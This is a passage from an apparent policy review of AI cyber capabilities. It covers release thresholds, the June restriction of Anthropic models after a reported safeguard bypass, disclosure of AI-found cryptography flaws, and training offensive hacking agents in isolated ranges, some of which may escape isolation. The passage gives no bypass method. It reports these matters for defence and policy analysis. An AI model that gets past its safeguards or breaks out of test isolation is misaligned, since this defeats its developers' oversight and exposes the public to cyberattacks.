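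### Thresholds that lead to action

Test results are of little use unless someone has decided how to act on them. *Tipping the Scales* recommends that regulators announce in advance which levels of cyber capability would trigger oversight. Zhuo and colleagues propose assigning each version of an offensive agent to a release tier based on its measured ability.

The need for such rules became clear in June, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic objected that the flaws the models found this way were simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. There was no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. The government lifted the restriction 18 days later, after CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has since proposed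 a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which a bypass scores 0 if public tools can produce an equivalent result just as easily. The scale seems a sensible starting point, but it is a draft by a company whose own products would be rated on it.

A capable model can also stay below a fixed threshold by chance. Suppose a government restricted any model that completed a range at least once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would escape restriction about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 29 attempts, that chance would fall below 5%, and the whole test would cost about $2,300 on The Last Ones. It is harder to stop a developer from testing half-heartedly to stay below the threshold, which is another reason for independent access. Thresholds for known kinds of attack would also miss unexpected research results, which need a separate procedure.

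### Who should hear about a mathematical weakness

Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and keeps it secret until a patch is ready, a period called an embargo. But no single company or developer can fix a weakness in a widely used algorithm. Browsers, websites, devices and the authorities that issue security certificates may all have to change, often in a particular order.

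The current migration depends on several parties, because a website can't switch to a new kind of certificate until an authority issues it and visitors' browsers accept it. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common kind of certificate-authority key on 15 March 2027. Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February. Cloudflare has moved its target for full migration from 2029 to 2027.

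HAWK was a much easier case because it had known designers and no users. Anthropic could warn the designers first and inform NIST's public mailing list when it published the attack in July. Anthropic wrote in that announcement that "it would be prudent to consider how researchers should react" to a weakness with an immediate real-world impact. It had not settled the question and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about their findings on deployed cryptography and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, as their joint statement explains.

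The obvious bodies to receive such reports all have limitations. NIST sets the civilian standards, but its statement of 3 December does not name any algorithm, and Soghoian points out that the statement's reassurance seems to cover only research that Anthropic had already published. The NSA has the expertise to check a secret attack, but it also breaks codes and could benefit from keeping such an attack secret. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it discovers, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers weaknesses in mathematics.

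Independent cryptographers are a promising alternative, and they can work quickly. Anthropic shared its lattice results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, and the group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later. The group found no practical threat to NIST's current standards but expected others to improve the attack soon. A standing group of this kind, with members from several countries and an agreed way to warn the public, could check results that companies can't yet publish, although more people would then know about each unpublished result.

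CIRG also recommends measures that would limit the damage from any single discovery. Organisations can combine schemes that rely on different mathematical problems, and design systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Standards bodies can approve a wider variety of algorithms so that an attack on one kind of mathematics would endanger fewer systems, although some of these algorithms would be slower.

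### How long a discovery can stay secret

Experience with ordinary software suggests that AI makes embargoes less reliable. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Lang, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, has seen separate groups report the same flaw during an embargo. In a reply, Bagnall estimates that maintainers of the file-sharing software Samba receive perhaps a third of valid security bugs more than once. But Bagnall also sees a reason to coordinate repairs, because models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement.

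Both points apply to cryptography to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, so other well-equipped groups may be able to do the same. However, both companies used unreleased models, which few people can run. If, for illustration, another group had a 5% chance of finding a given weakness in any month, the secret would have a 74% chance of lasting six months, 29% of lasting two years and 9% of lasting four. Secrecy would then help companies that finish their migration in the first half of 2027 much more than it would help agencies with deadlines in 2030 and 2031.

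One compromise is to name the affected algorithm and explain how urgent the problem is, but withhold the method. This would let outsiders plan properly and might prevent some of the panic, but it would also show attackers where to search. Even knowing that a weakness exists may help them, since Mythos Preview stopped working on AES until a researcher insisted that it look for new ideas. Naming the algorithm is therefore easier to justify once the most important systems have moved to a replacement.

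Separately, the NSA is reportedly considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research itself. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that these would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic also oppose such limits, pointing out that American companies are not the only ones doing this work. Both companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but a US restriction would not bind foreign researchers. Controls on who can use the strongest models for this research, and on who sees the results, seem easier to defend than a general limit.

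### Building attackers for defence

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should train AI agents to hack before criminals do. They would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges, which would have no uncontrolled internet connection and would keep tamper-evident logs of everything the agents do. The flaws the agents find would help train separate defensive agents, which companies could release widely to detect attacks and repair software.

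The main objection is that the offensive agents may spread. Zhuo and colleagues criticise access controls because even restricted models can leak, and others can copy or rebuild them. The same criticism would apply to their own agents. They acknowledge that keeping expert-level hacking ability with responsible researchers would be a significant challenge, and suggest strict access controls as one possible solution. The Hugging Face incident also shows the risk of relying on isolation, because OpenAI believed that its test environment was isolated.

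These risks depend on how much offensive ability the agents add to that of existing models. GPT-6.2 Astra can already break into a hardened network, so using it to find flaws in a well-built range creates little new offensive ability. Training a specialised agent that is much better at hacking would create a new capability that could be stolen. Defenders could start with existing models and train stronger attackers only if those models failed to find important flaws.

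### The limits of national control

The June restriction also showed how imprecise government control of access can be. *Sovereign by necessity?* explains that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person, including foreign citizens living in the United States, use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

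The paper compares the directive with two earlier attempts to control technology. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Open-weight models raise the same problem. For closed models, a better comparison is satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States could deny other countries GPS in a crisis helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Repeated restrictions on AI could similarly push allies towards models that Washington can't monitor.

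Other governments have even less control. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power that companies use to develop and run advanced models, and China could also restrict access to future Chinese models. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources and keep open-weight models as a partial backup. A country with enough hardware can test an open-weight model itself, but testing a closed one requires cooperation from the developer and perhaps the developer's government.
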